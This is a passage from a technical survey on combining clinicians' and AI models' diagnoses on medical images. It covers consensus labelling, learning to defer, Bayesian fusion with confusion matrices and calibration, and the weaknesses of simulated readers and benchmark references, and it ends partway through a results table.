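In a hypothetical example, three pathologists each read every slide and choose among four classes, with $A_0=0.4$. Pathologists A and B each agree with their colleagues 76% of the time and C 82%, which gives weights of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.70. These rates give a $P$ of about 0.89. The classifier matches the majority vote on 85% of slides, so its weight is $0.75\times\sqrt3$, or 1.30. On one slide, A and B choose "serrated lesion" and C chooses "adenoma", while the classifier assigns 95% to adenoma and 3% to serrated lesion. The weighted average is 59% for adenoma and 35% for serrated lesion, so CROWDLAB reverses the majority vote, which it would not have done without the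 classifier.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates a full confusion matrix for every annotator without using the images, which takes many labels per person. CROWDLAB needs fewer because it uses only one shared number, $P$, and one weight per annotator, but it can't represent a pathologist who is reliable in general but habitually calls adenomas serrated. Its results also depend on the classifier. Goh and colleagues warn that overconfident predictions make the consensus look better than it is, so they require held-out predictions.

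The classifier adds more when the human labels are worse. *Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the LECODU system, compares majority vote with CROWDLAB on everyday photographs with three synthetic labels each. When about half of the labels are wrong (a 50% noise rate), majority vote gives the true class for 69% of the images and CROWDLAB for 98%. With 20% noise, the figures are 94% and 99%. On the Chaoyang slides, which have labels from real pathologists, both reach 99%.

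The large gain at 50% noise probably comes mainly from the classifier, which reached 96% accuracy on new photographs despite the bad labels, thanks to a noise-resistant training method. On Chaoyang, the classifier reaches only 82%, and the vote makes few errors to correct. The 98% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well CROWDLAB would work for a hospital with three decent readers and a mediocre model.

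### Four datasets that recur

Most medical experiments in this field use a few public datasets. The accuracies below come from the 2026 paper by Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Readers | Accuracy against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaoyang | Bowel tissue, four classes | Three pathologists | About 88%, 91% and 99% |
| NIH chest X-rays | Airspace opacity, present or absent | Three readers | About 80%, 89% and 94% |
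| MiceBone | Images of mouse bone | Eight annotators | 84% to 86% |
| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | Invented by the researchers | Whatever the researchers choose |

Chaoyang's original test set cannot be used to test a joint prediction with recorded readings, because it contains only image patches on which all three pathologists agree. If their shared label is the truth, every reader is perfect and there is nothing to correct. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) therefore sets up new benchmarks with fallible labels in both training and testing. Its Chaoyang split has 4,724 training patches, 862 of them with one dissenting pathologist, and 1,435 test patches, 449 of them with a dissenter. No patient appears in both sets.

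The new test set is harder than the training set, since pathologists disagree on 31% of its patches, compared with 18% in the training set. An error table fitted to the training patches will therefore somewhat underestimate how often pathologists err on the test patches.

The NIH readers labelled four findings, and researchers usually pick airspace opacity because its positives and negatives are reasonably balanced. This dataset also has a better reference than Chaoyang, because a panel of radiologists decided the final labels. However, reported reader accuracy varies between papers. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) describes a single NIH expert who is 99% accurate, which matches none of the three readers in the table. Results on NIH are therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose labels were used as the human's.

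### A reference that favours the people who made it

Suppose three readers are each right 85% of the time on a two-class problem, with independent errors, and a researcher uses their majority vote as the reference label. Each reader then appears to be right 87.3% of the time, because their own vote helps decide the label. An equally accurate model with independent errors appears to be right only 80.7% of the time. If the model replaces one reader in the vote, the model appears to be right 87.3% of the time and the excluded reader 80.7%.

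A joint prediction's measured accuracy can be inflated even more than the clinician's or the model's. If the reference label is the majority vote of the model, the tested clinician and one other reader, then whenever the clinician and the model agree, their answer becomes the reference label. The joint prediction is always scored as correct on those cases, even though the clinician and the model are actually both wrong on 2.25% of all cases.

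It is hard to tell how much this matters on Chaoyang. The reference matches the majority vote of the same three pathologists on 99% of the training images, and it matches one of them on about 99% of images. That pathologist may be almost always right on a task where the other two err about one time in ten. Or the reference may largely follow the three pathologists' own opinions, in which case the 99% accuracy would mostly show that this pathologist usually agrees with the majority.

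LECODU and its predecessor both train on CROWDLAB labels, which incorporate their own model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues argue, fairly, that most real datasets offer nothing cleaner to learn from. In the tests on everyday photographs, the original labels serve as the truth, so the circularity doesn't affect the reported scores, but it still affects what the system learns. Both systems keep only images with a quality score above 0.5. This tends to remove the cases where readers and model disagree most, which are the ones a fusion method can learn the most from. As Zhang and colleagues describe LECODU, the predictions that go into CROWDLAB are also for images its model has already trained on, not held-out images, although the noise-resistant training should limit the damage.

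It is safest to build the test reference from the readings of people who are not being tested, without using the model. Against a separate panel of three readers like those above, the clinician and the model would both score 80.7%. This understates their accuracy because the panel makes mistakes, but it does so equally for both. The NIH panel comes close to this arrangement. *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) notes that the members of such a panel are most likely not the clinicians who will later work with the system. This helps with fairness, but the panel's labels then give no information about how those clinicians err, so the hospital has to collect their readings separately.

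### Simulated readers

One person rarely labels a whole test set. In CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, 2,571 people supplied about 51 labels per image, so each person saw roughly 200 images. Pitawela and colleagues wanted to test their system with one person at a time on thousands of images, so they estimated each person's confusion matrix from the labels that person gave. They then drew a label for every test image from the matrix row for the image's true class. They simulated Chaoyang readers the same way.

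A reader simulated this way is as likely to misread a textbook adenoma as a borderline one, whereas real readers and models make most of their errors on borderline adenomas.

Simulating a reader this way can inflate the measured gain from combining predictions. Suppose a reader and a model each err on 2% of easy images and 28% of hard ones, and half of the images are hard, so each is right 85% of the time. When the model is wrong, the image is usually a hard one, and the real reader is right in only 74% of those cases. A simulated reader with the same overall accuracy is right in 85% of them, so the measured gain includes corrections that a real clinician would not have made. The simulation makes the reader's errors independent of the model's within each class, an assumption that Nalisnick and colleagues showed to be unsafe.

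The simulation is more likely to overstate the gain than to understate it, because human and model errors were positively correlated in the experiments on photographs. It would understate the gain if clinicians were good at exactly the images the model gets wrong, since a class-level table doesn't capture that pattern either.

Pitawela and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated test labels for Chaoyang and the clothing pictures might not fully match those of real annotators. They argue that the method preserves each annotator's pattern of confusions, and that their CIFAR experiments are more realistic because they start from human labels for both training and test images. But the test labels in those experiments also come from confusion matrices, so the same objection applies.

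The FairHAI benchmark, from Zhang and colleagues' work on fairness, uses an even simpler simulated reader. It flips the correct label at random in a fixed share of cases: 2% for the skin lesions in HAM10000 and 5% for two large sets of chest X-rays. For mammograms, it flips 8% of labels for patients aged 55 or under and 2% for older patients. These error rates are meant to be about three percentage points below the initial model's, in line with a published comparison of clinicians and AI. The benchmark therefore assumes that the clinician is more accurate than the model, and that the clinician makes more errors on younger patients' mammograms. The second assumption is awkward because the benchmark also measures fairness between age groups.

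Zhang and colleagues defend the design as a controlled and reproducible way to compare methods. They say it isn't a complete model of clinical behaviour, and they don't claim that real errors are random or unrelated to how hard a case is. This defence is reasonable for ranking methods, provided that no method relies more than the others on the errors being independent, but it doesn't show that a clinic would see a gain of the same size.

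The two experts invented for HAM10000 in the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues have a different weakness, which is that their error patterns are set by groups of diagnoses. Other experts invented this way are fully reliable on some groups and wrong half the time on the rest. A system that learns which expert suits which group will do well with them, but actual dermatologists' strengths are unlikely to divide so neatly.

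### How many readings, and what to do about missing ones

Deferral methods need a human reading of every training case. Fusion methods that learn from recorded pairs of clinician and AI predictions have a similar need, which grows with the number of experts. The most common workaround is to collect a few readings and use a model to predict the rest.

Hemmer and colleagues generate artificial readings for the images that the clinician has not read. They first train a network on the reference labels to extract features from each image. They then train a second model, on the few images that the clinician has read, to predict from those features whether the clinician will be right. This second model also learns from unread images. When it makes a confident prediction for a mildly altered copy of an image, it is trained to make the same prediction for a heavily distorted copy. Each unread image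 then gets an artificial reading, which is the true class if the model predicts that the clinician would be right and a random wrong class otherwise.

With real radiologists' readings of the NIH X-rays, six readings per class were enough for every deferral method tested to outperform both the radiologist and the model. On average, the systems reached 98.96% of the accuracy they had with a full set of readings. That percentage is a share of total accuracy, not of the gain over the radiologist or the model alone. If a full set gives 92% accuracy, 98.96% of it is 91.0%, so when the better of the two alone is at 90%, about half the gain is lost.

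Their shortcut also suits deferral better than fusion. With more than two classes, a joint prediction can use *which* wrong label the clinician tends to write, but the artificial readings choose the wrong label at random. Hemmer and colleagues justify this simplification for experts who don't systematically confuse particular classes, but a confusion matrix is meant to exploit that kind of confusion.

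Estimating those confusions directly takes many more readings. Pitawela and colleagues use 20 labels per class to characterise an annotator, or 80 for the four classes of Chaoyang. If a pathologist calls 5% of adenomas serrated, there is a 36% chance that they will make no such mistake in 20 adenomas, and the table will then show a rate of zero. Estimating the rate to within two percentage points takes about 475 adenomas. Twenty labels per class may be enough to place a reader in a group of similar readers, which is what Pitawela and colleagues use them for, but a table estimated from them for an individual reader would be rough.

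Nguyen and colleagues treat a missing reading as a hidden variable. Their method uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability of each possible missing label from the image, the true class and the current model of each expert. The second refits the classifier, the gating model and the models of the experts, treating those probabilities as data. They tested the method by deleting between 30% and 70% of the readings at random on datasets that included Chaoyang, NIH and MiceBone, and it matched or outperformed earlier methods.

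Randomly deleted readings are easier to handle than the missing readings in hospital data, which are not missing at random. For example, a senior pathologist may read mostly the slides that a junior colleague found difficult. A method that doesn't allow for this may underrate the best reader in the department, because that pathologist's recorded accuracy comes mostly from hard slides.

Charusaie and colleagues use active learning, in which the algorithm selects the images that the expert should read next so that each reading is as informative as possible. The expert must therefore be available during training, whereas Hemmer and colleagues' method can work from whatever readings already exist.

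*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses the fewest readings per expert so far. It trains one model for a whole group of experts and describes each expert by as few as two past decisions per class. Deferral systems trained on the resulting artificial readings quickly approached the accuracy of those trained on complete readings. But all ten experts were synthetic. Each was always right on about four fifths of the classes and always wrong on the others, so two readings per class were enough to describe an expert completely. A clinician who misreads 10% of the cases in a class would make no errors in two readings 81% of the time.

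Some recent work avoids the problem or does not address it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a deferral rule that requires no training. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) still assumes that every expert's output is recorded for the training cases, and states that its theory does not cover missing annotations or changes in the experts' behaviour.

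## Combining the two predictions by probability

The simplest fusion method leaves the model unchanged. Kerrigan and colleagues start with the model's probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule, treating the clinician's label as new evidence. A hospital has to estimate only a correction to the model's probabilities and the clinician's confusion matrix.

### The rule, with three classes

Let $p_k$ be the model's corrected probability for class $k$, and let $c_{k,h}$ be the share of class-$k$ cases to which this reader gives the label $h$. The joint probability of class $k$ is

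$$P(y=k\mid h,p)=\frac{c_{k,h}\,p_k}{\sum_j c_{j,h}\,p_j}$$

The numerator multiplies the model's probability for a class by the chance that the reader would give this label if that class were true. The denominator rescales the products so they add up to 1.

Suppose a skin lesion could be a naevus (an ordinary mole), a melanoma or a benign keratosis. The model gives keratosis the highest probability by a small margin, and the reader says "naevus".

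| | Naevus | Melanoma | Keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| How often this reader says "naevus" when the class is true | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.020 |
| Joint probability | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

The combined prediction is melanoma, which neither the reader nor the model chose. The reader's label of naevus nearly rules out keratosis, because this reader seldom mistakes a keratosis for a naevus. But the reader also calls half of all melanomas naevi, so the label favours naevus over melanoma by only 1.2 to 1. The model favours melanoma over naevus by 1.4 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the label.

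No deferral rule could return melanoma here, since it has to choose between the model's prediction of keratosis and the reader's prediction of naevus. The example uses an unusually poor reader to make the effect visible. On the Chaoyang slides, Pitawela and colleagues found very few cases where the combined prediction was right and both the model and the reader were wrong.

### Calibrating the model

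Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the rule needs calibrated probabilities. The usual correction is temperature scaling. If $q_k$ is the network's raw probability for class $k$, the corrected one is

$$p_k=\frac{q_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's first choice never changes. To find $T$, one takes cases the network did not train on and picks the value that gives their true classes the highest probability overall.

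Suppose an overconfident model's raw output for the lesion in the example is 95% keratosis. The right temperature for this model is 2, so calibration takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1.

| | Naevus | Melanoma | Keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Joint probability from the raw output | 8% | 27% | 65% |
| Calibrated output | 8% | 16% | 76% |
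| Joint probability from the calibrated output | 29% | 48% | 23% |

The reader's label favours melanoma over keratosis by 10 to 1 (50% against 5%). The model's raw output favours keratosis by about 24 to 1, which outweighs the reader's label. Calibration reduces those odds to 4.9 to 1, so the reader's label outweighs the model's output and the combined prediction changes from keratosis, a harmless growth, to melanoma, a cancer.

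Calibration matters less when the model's prediction is uncertain. If the model in the first example had been overconfident by the same factor, its raw output would have been 18%, 36% and 46%, and the joint probability of melanoma would have been 57% instead of 51%.

Kerrigan and colleagues sharpened and flattened a classifier's probabilities without changing its first choices. The combination made about as many errors as the classifier alone when the probabilities were very sharp, about as many as the human alone when they were very flat, and the fewest in between. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't determine how useful it is in a combination, because two models with the same first choices can assign them different probabilities.

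To check calibration, one can group cases by the model's confidence in its first choice and compare each group's average confidence with its share of right answers. The average gap is the expected calibration error. For one classifier of everyday photographs, calibrating on ten labelled pictures reduced this error from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points, and using 5,000 pictures did no better. This is plausible because temperature scaling fits a single number, $T$, and Kerrigan and colleagues also gave it a sensible starting guess of about 1.6.

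A good score on this check is not quite enough for fusion, because the check covers only the model's first choice, while the rule multiplies every probability. In both skin examples, the winning class was the model's second choice. Each class is therefore worth checking separately.

Temperature scaling also can't correct for a change in how common each disease is. A model developed on images of which 30% showed melanoma will overestimate the probability of melanoma in a clinic where only 3% of images show it. The standard remedy is to multiply each class's probability by its share in the clinic, divide by its share in the development data, and rescale the results to sum to 1. The reader's matrix should not need this correction because each of its rates is calculated within a single true class, although readers may diagnose differently when a disease is rare.

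### Estimating the reader's confusion matrix

The obvious way to estimate each entry is to count, for example, what share of the melanomas this reader has seen they called naevi. This estimate is unreliable when there are few readings. Suppose the true share is 50% and the hospital has 20 melanomas to estimate it from. The reader has a one-in-four chance of calling eight or fewer of them naevi. The estimate is then at most 40%, the product for melanoma drops to 0.14 or less, and the joint answer in the first example becomes naevus.

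Rare mistakes cause a worse problem. If the reader has seen ten keratoses and called none of them a naevus, the estimated rate of that mistake is zero. The reader's label "naevus" would then rule out keratosis, even if the model gave keratosis a probability of 99.9%.

Kerrigan and colleagues avoid zeros with a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding imaginary readings to the real ones. For example, one could add ten imaginary keratoses and suppose the reader got eight right, called one a naevus and called one a melanoma. The estimated rate for "naevus" is then one in 20, or 5%. As real readings accumulate, the imaginary ones affect the estimate less.

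"Learning to Complement" sets the reader's assumed accuracy equal to the classifier's accuracy on its training images, because that figure requires no human labels. This is a strange choice for a hospital, since a network can be nearly perfect on its own training images. The published accuracy of comparable readers would be a better default.

With this prior, a combination fitted to as few as ten labelled pictures made fewer errors than the human or the classifier alone. But ten pictures in ten classes is about one per class, which is too few to learn how a person errs. The matrix must have come almost entirely from the prior, which treats all wrong labels as equally likely. In the skin example, assuming by default that the reader is right 80% of the time and spreads the remaining 20% evenly would make the joint probability 73% for naevus and 13% for melanoma, so the combined answer would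 repeat the reader's mistake.

Medical readers do confuse particular pairs of classes. For skin lesions, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) constructs a matrix meant to reproduce dermatologists' known confusions. In this matrix, dermatologists recognise 67% of squamous cell carcinomas and call 18% of them actinic keratoses, a precancerous condition. If their errors were spread evenly over the seven wrong classes, the second figure would be less than 5%. Ten readings may therefore be enough to start using the method, but many more are needed to make use of the particular confusions of each reader.

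The readings can come from different images than those used to calibrate the model. A hospital could take the matrix from an old audit of its radiologists and the temperature from the model's trial run, even if the two share no cases. Most other fusion methods need both predictions for the same cases. The rule can work without shared cases only because it assumes that the clinician and the model err independently within each class, and the hospital can't check that assumption without shared cases.

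### When both find the same image hard

The rule uses the same rate for every keratosis, whether it looks typical or not. Suppose the reader mistakes 5% of all keratoses for naevi, but 15% of those the model classifies with low confidence, because poor lighting or an odd shape makes them harder for both to classify. The model had low confidence in the first example, so 15% would be the right rate. Keratosis would then have a joint probability of 16%, nearly three times the 6% the rule gives.

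*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) considers independence most plausible on easy cases, where people's mistakes are rare and resemble random slips. But a second prediction is least useful on those cases.

Measurements on photographs fit this view. Kerrigan and colleagues calculated how much knowing the person's label helps predict the classifier's label once the true class is known, with 0 meaning independence. On CIFAR-10H, where people and classifiers both make few errors, the values were 0.03 to 0.04. On ImageNet-16H, the distorted photographs Steyvers and colleagues also used, the value for one classifier rose from 0.12 on the least distorted pictures to 0.31 on the most distorted.

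Kerrigan and colleagues argue from earlier work on similar methods that the rule can still pick the right class when the independence assumption fails. The failure affects the rule's probabilities more, but a second temperature, fitted to the joint probabilities, can partly correct them. On the most distorted images, this step reduced the combination's calibration error from 8.5 to 4.5 percentage points without changing any answers.

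Shared evidence also affects which temperature to use for the model. Nalisnick and colleagues combined human labels for ImageNet-16H with versions of one classifier that differed only in temperature. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combination, and accuracy was highest with a version whose calibration error was 22 percentage points. They repeated the test on skin lesions from HAM10000 with simulated readers. When the simulated reader was a second copy of the model's own network, the worst-calibrated version gave the highest accuracy. When the simulated reader used only the patient's age, sex and the site of the lesion, the best-calibrated version gave the best results on every measure.

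This is consistent with the advice to calibrate. Kerrigan and colleagues found that calibrated probabilities usually did better than raw ones, while Nalisnick and colleagues tried a range of temperatures and found some that did better still. A hospital with enough cases read by both a clinician and the model should probably choose the temperature that gives the best joint predictions, even if it makes the model alone less well calibrated.

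Logistic regression learns how much weight to give each model probability and each possible label. It includes the multiplication rule as a special case, and it can reduce the weights when the two sources overlap. In Kerrigan and colleagues' experiments, it sometimes made slightly fewer errors but needed far more labelled cases.

### Early results on photographs

The main experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used everyday photographs, online volunteers or paid workers, and image classifiers that are now old. Kerrigan and colleagues fitted the combination on 70% of the pictures and tested it on the rest. These are some of their error rates, in per cent:

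| Pictures and classifier | Human | Classifier | Joint, from the two labels only | Joint, raw probabilities | Joint, calibrated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10H, DenseNet | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, least distorted, VGG-19 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-16H, most distorted, VGG-19 | 39.8 | 22.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 | 19.6 |

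The calibrated combination made fewer errors than either the human or the classifier alone in every row. Even combining with ResNet-110, which made more than twice as many errors as the human, reduced the human's error rate by about a sixth. In the two CIFAR-10H rows, the benefit came from the classifier's probabilities, since a combination that used only the classifier's first choice did no better than the better of the two alone. Calibrating the probabilities reduced errors further in every row except the last. On the least distorted ImageNet-16H pictures, combining with raw probabilities did worse than combining the two labels alone, while combining with calibrated probabilities did better.

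For each picture in these tests, Kerrigan and colleagues drew one label at random from those that different people had given and used it as the "human" prediction. The confusion matrix therefore describes an average participant, and the experiment can't show how much a matrix for an individual reader would help.

The 2022 paper by Steyvers and colleagues also uses the person's stated confidence and drops the earlier paper's independence assumption. It uses the same model of correlated scores that gave the formula for a pair's accuracy. The classifier's scores are observed, while the person's are hidden and influence which label the person picks and how much confidence they report. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation technique, draws many plausible values for the correlation, the other parameters and the unknown true classes. The class drawn most often for each test picture is the answer.

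They also measured what each ingredient contributes. The figures are percentages of right answers, averaged over five classifiers:

| What the combination uses | Least distorted | Most distorted |
|---|---|---|
| The two labels only | 89.5 | 63.6 |
| Also the classifier's probabilities | 92.5 | 70.7 |
| Also a model of errors in each class | 92.8 | 73.8 |
| Also the person's confidence | 93.3 | 74.8 |

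The classifier's probabilities helped most. Across all levels of distortion, the person's confidence and the confusion matrix, which models their errors class by class, helped about equally. This matters because a clinician can give a confidence rating in a second, while a good confusion matrix takes hundreds of readings.

The more realistic model requires an estimate of the correlation between the two parties, which in turn requires cases that both have read. This estimate matters because the correlation limits how much they can gain from each other. Byun and Wilder note that the 2022 paper's theoretical conditions for complementarity treat such parameters as known. Steyvers and colleagues also gave all participants the same parameters, because they had too few readings per person to estimate them individually.

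### Successors and tests on medical images

Later work has made the approach simpler or broader. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* replaces the Bayesian model with logistic regression, which can weight the judgements of any number of people and machines by their confidence. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) keeps the correlated scores and extends them to a group of named experts. On two medical tasks and two sets of photographs, its system predicted the group's majority vote without error while consulting fewer experts than the alternatives, including a modified Kerrigan's rule. Because the experiment treated the majority vote as the truth, it does not show whether diagnoses would improve.

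*PLACO* (2026) uses confusion matrices to guess what label a person would give before anyone asks them. The guess comes from the model's output, so it can help decide whom to ask but adds no new evidence about the diagnosis. Its tests again used CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H.

*Bridging Expertise and Data* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct medical application of the multiplication rule. Patients in the study may have several diseases at once, so the researchers apply the rule to whole sets of diseases, with the same kind of Dirichlet prior. For one of their models, fusion raised the share of images with every label correct from 34% to 76% for retinal images, from 67% to 83% for chest X-rays with four possible findings, and from 3% to 71% for chest X-rays with nine.

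The results don't include the experts' accuracy alone, so these seemingly enormous gains are hard to judge. A model that gets 3% right can hardly have contributed much to a score of 71%, and the experts may have been nearly as good without it. Nine findings can form 512 different sets, so the matrix has 262,144 entries, and nearly all of them must come from the prior.

*BayesPath* (2026) offers better evidence that a confusion matrix can recover an answer nobody gave, although its votes come from AI readings of different views of a pathology slide and not from clinicians. On three collections of slides, none of the votes was right in 17.0%, 11.1% and 7.5% of cases. The system still got 38.9%, 44.7% and 32.0% of those slides right by treating the votes as typical misreadings of some other tissue, compared with 23.0%, 17.3% and 14.0% without the matrix. It estimated the matrix without reference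 labels, and the estimated confusions matched the true ones fairly well, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.75 on the two collections where this was checked. Kerrigan and colleagues' method can also learn without reference labels, by expectation–maximisation, but that version needs more human readings.

The form of the model's uncertainty may also matter. In *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026) study how the choice of which network parameters to treat as random affects a combined human–AI decision on two medical tasks.

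*Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a review, reports a study by Cai and colleagues that measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random scan with cancer gets a higher score than a random scan without. On the internal test set, it was 0.89 for the AI, 0.89 for the radiologists and 0.94 for the two combined. Among cases with a pathology result, the figures were 0.85, 0.78 and 0.87, so the gain over the better of the two fell from 0.05 to 0.02. Patients who have a biopsy are a selected group, which may explain part of the difference. On external scans, the gain was 0.03. The study supports combining AI output with a radiologist's reading in general, but not the multiplication rule in particular.

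None of these tests shows the rule itself outperforming both a clinician and a model on medical images, so the case for using it in medicine still rests on the results with photographs and on how little it requires.

### Where the method fits

The rule suits a hospital that has bought a locked commercial model. Fitting a temperature and a confusion matrix requires only the model's output, so the vendor need not reveal or retrain anything. The hospital refits only the temperature when the vendor updates the model, and fits only a new confusion matrix when a radiologist joins. The product must output a probability for every class, though. If it shows only its first choice or a red flag, the hospital has to use the weaker method of combining two labels.

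The method also suits a hospital with few labelled readings, because its prior makes it usable from the start. With thousands of cases read by both the clinician and the AI, logistic regression or a neural network can learn to combine their predictions and capture dependence between them that this method ignores.

A clinician can also check the result by hand. For the lesion in the first example, the explanation would be that the model's odds were 1.4 to 1 for melanoma over naevus, that a "naevus" call from this reader favours naevus by only 1.2 to 1, and that the reader has called half of past melanomas naevi. A clinician who thinks the last figure is out of date can replace it and see whether the answer changes.

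## Training the model around the clinician's mistakes

The multiplication rule leaves the model unchanged. Wilder and colleagues (2020) instead train the model on past cases that include a human label, so that it becomes most accurate where people tend to be wrong, even if it becomes less accurate where they are right.

Their experiments compare two ways of training. In fixed training, the researchers first train the model to predict the true class as well as it can alone, then fit a query rule that determines when to ask the human. In joint training, they train the model and the query rule together to optimize the team's result. Joint training is separate from joint prediction, since a jointly trained system may still let one party decide each case, and a model trained alone can contribute to a joint prediction.

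### A loss computed on the mixed answer

The decision to ask is a yes or a no, which gives training no slope to follow. During training, Wilder and colleagues therefore let $q(x)$ be any number between 0 and 1 and minimise

$$\ell\big(y,\;q(x)\,m(x,h)+(1-q(x))\,m(x)\big)+c\,q(x)$$

Here $\ell$ is any standard loss, $m(x)$ is the model's probabilities for all the classes, and $c$ is again the cost of asking. In the simplest version, $m(x,h)$ is the human's label, written as a probability of 100% for the class the human named.

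Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The table shows how much the loss falls when the model's own probability for that class rises from 10% to 90%. It leaves out the query cost, which is the same either way.

| Case | Loss at 10% | Loss at 90% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human not asked ($q=0$) | 2.30 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| Human mostly relied on ($q=0.9$) and right | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
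| Human mostly relied on ($q=0.9$) and wrong | 4.61 | 2.41 | 2.20 |

Improving the model gains almost nothing when the human is right, because the combined answer is already good, but when the human is wrong, it gains as much as it would if no human had been consulted. If pathologists nearly always get a kind of image right, improving the model on those images gains little, so a network that can't fit everything will fit the others instead.

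Wilder and colleagues first tried a more direct formula, which computes a separate loss for each party and averages the two with weights $q$ and $1-q$, but training was often unstable. It also makes poorer use of the human's mistakes, because at $q=0.9$ it shrinks the model's gain to a tenth even when the human is wrong.

When the system is in use, it has to turn $q$ back into a decision about whether to ask the human. It asks for a label when $(1-q)$ times the model's highest probability is less than $q$, because any label the human gave would then have the highest probability in the mix. With $q=0.4$, the system asks if the model's top class has a probability of 60%, since $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, but not if it has 90%.

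This version is deferral in practice. Wilder and colleagues think it outperforms a version with a separate model for $m(x,h)$ because, once the human has been asked, their answer is usually the right one, so the extra model mostly adds parameters to fit.

Mozannar and colleagues later wrote that losses of this family, which treat the human and the model as a mixture of experts, had failed in experiments because they are hard to optimise. That criticism fits the discarded formula better than the one above. Their proposed replacement is twice the logarithmic version of the formula above, with the human's label passed through and no query cost. They prove that minimising this loss yields an error-free classifier and rejector if the family of models contains such a pair and allows all of a model's scores to be multiplied by a constant. This proof gives the 2020 loss more theoretical support than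 it had when it appeared.

### The value-of-information version

The other method in the 2020 paper does fuse the two predictions. It uses three neural networks:

- one estimates the true class from the image, $P(y\mid x)$;
- one estimates what the human would answer, $P(h\mid x)$;
- one estimates the true class from the image and the human's answer together, $P(y\mid x,h)$.

From these the system computes the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do after hearing the answer. Without asking, the best it can expect is

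$$u_{\text{no}}=\max_{\hat y}\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,u(y,\hat y)$$

If it asks, it will choose the best class after each possible answer, so it averages over the answers it might get:

$$u_{\text{ask}}=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,\max_{\hat y}\sum_y P(y\mid x,h)\,u(y,\hat y)\;-\;c$$

The system asks whenever $u_{\text{ask}}$ is larger. For example, the first network might give a slide of lymph node tissue a 30% chance of showing cancer. The second network estimates a 25% chance that the pathologist will report cancer. The third estimates that the chance of cancer would be 90% if the pathologist reported cancer and 10% if the pathologist reported "clear". Without asking, the system would answer "clear" and, by its own estimate, have a 70% chance of being right. With either report, that chance would be 90%, so asking is worthwhile at any cost below 0.20.

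On another slide the chance of cancer is 2%. The pathologist has a 3% chance of reporting cancer, and that report would raise the chance of cancer only to 40%. If a missed cancer and a false alarm count equally, the system would answer "clear" whatever the pathologist reported, so it doesn't ask, even if asking is free. If it did ask, it would overrule a report of cancer, which the simpler version can't do. If a missed cancer counts twice as much as a false alarm, a 40% chance is enough to change the answer, and asking lowers the expected loss from errors by 0.006.

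Fixed training trains each network on its own task, then calibrates its output by fitting an S-shaped curve to it (Platt scaling). Calibration is essential because the system uses these probabilities to calculate expected utilities. If the third network is overconfident, every query looks more useful than it is.

Joint training puts the whole calculation inside the loss. Both maxima and the final comparison are hard choices, so Wilder and colleagues replace them with soft ones. Instead of the best class's utility, the system uses an average over the classes, with weights proportional to the exponential of each class's utility. Instead of deciding whether to ask, it computes

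$$q=\frac{e^{u_{\text{ask}}}}{e^{u_{\text{ask}}}+e^{u_{\text{no}}}}$$

This $q$ mixes the outputs of the first and third networks in the same combined loss as before, which includes the query cost. The gradient of that loss passes back through all three networks. The calibration curves stay fixed during these updates, and the researchers refit them periodically.

The choice between asking and not asking is very soft. For the slide with a 30% chance of cancer, the soft utilities are 0.54 without asking and 0.65 with asking, so $q$ is only 0.53. With two classes and plain accuracy as the utility, the published formula keeps $q$ between 0.44 and 0.56 on every case. The first network therefore always keeps about half the weight during training, and the pull towards specialisation is weaker than in the simpler version.

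### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder and colleagues tested both methods on recorded human answers in two domains. In one, Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort pictures of galaxies into five classes. The human label came from one volunteer, and the reference label was the consensus of more than 30. They used 10,000 cases for training and 4,000 for testing.

The medical data came from CAMELYON16, a contest in detecting breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Pathologists had read 127 slides under realistic time pressure, and an expert with unlimited time supplied the reference diagnoses. A large image network first produced a map of suspicious regions on each slide. The jointly trained networks were small and received only summary features of that map, such as the size of the largest region.

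The results are reductions in total loss, meaning classification errors plus query costs, compared with a fixed system of the same size. A 20% reduction is therefore not the same as 20% fewer wrong diagnoses, since some of it may come from asking less often. These are the figures for the value-of-information version, across query costs from 0 to 0.2:

| Task | Network | Lowest | Average | Highest |
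|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | One layer | 21.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 2.1% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
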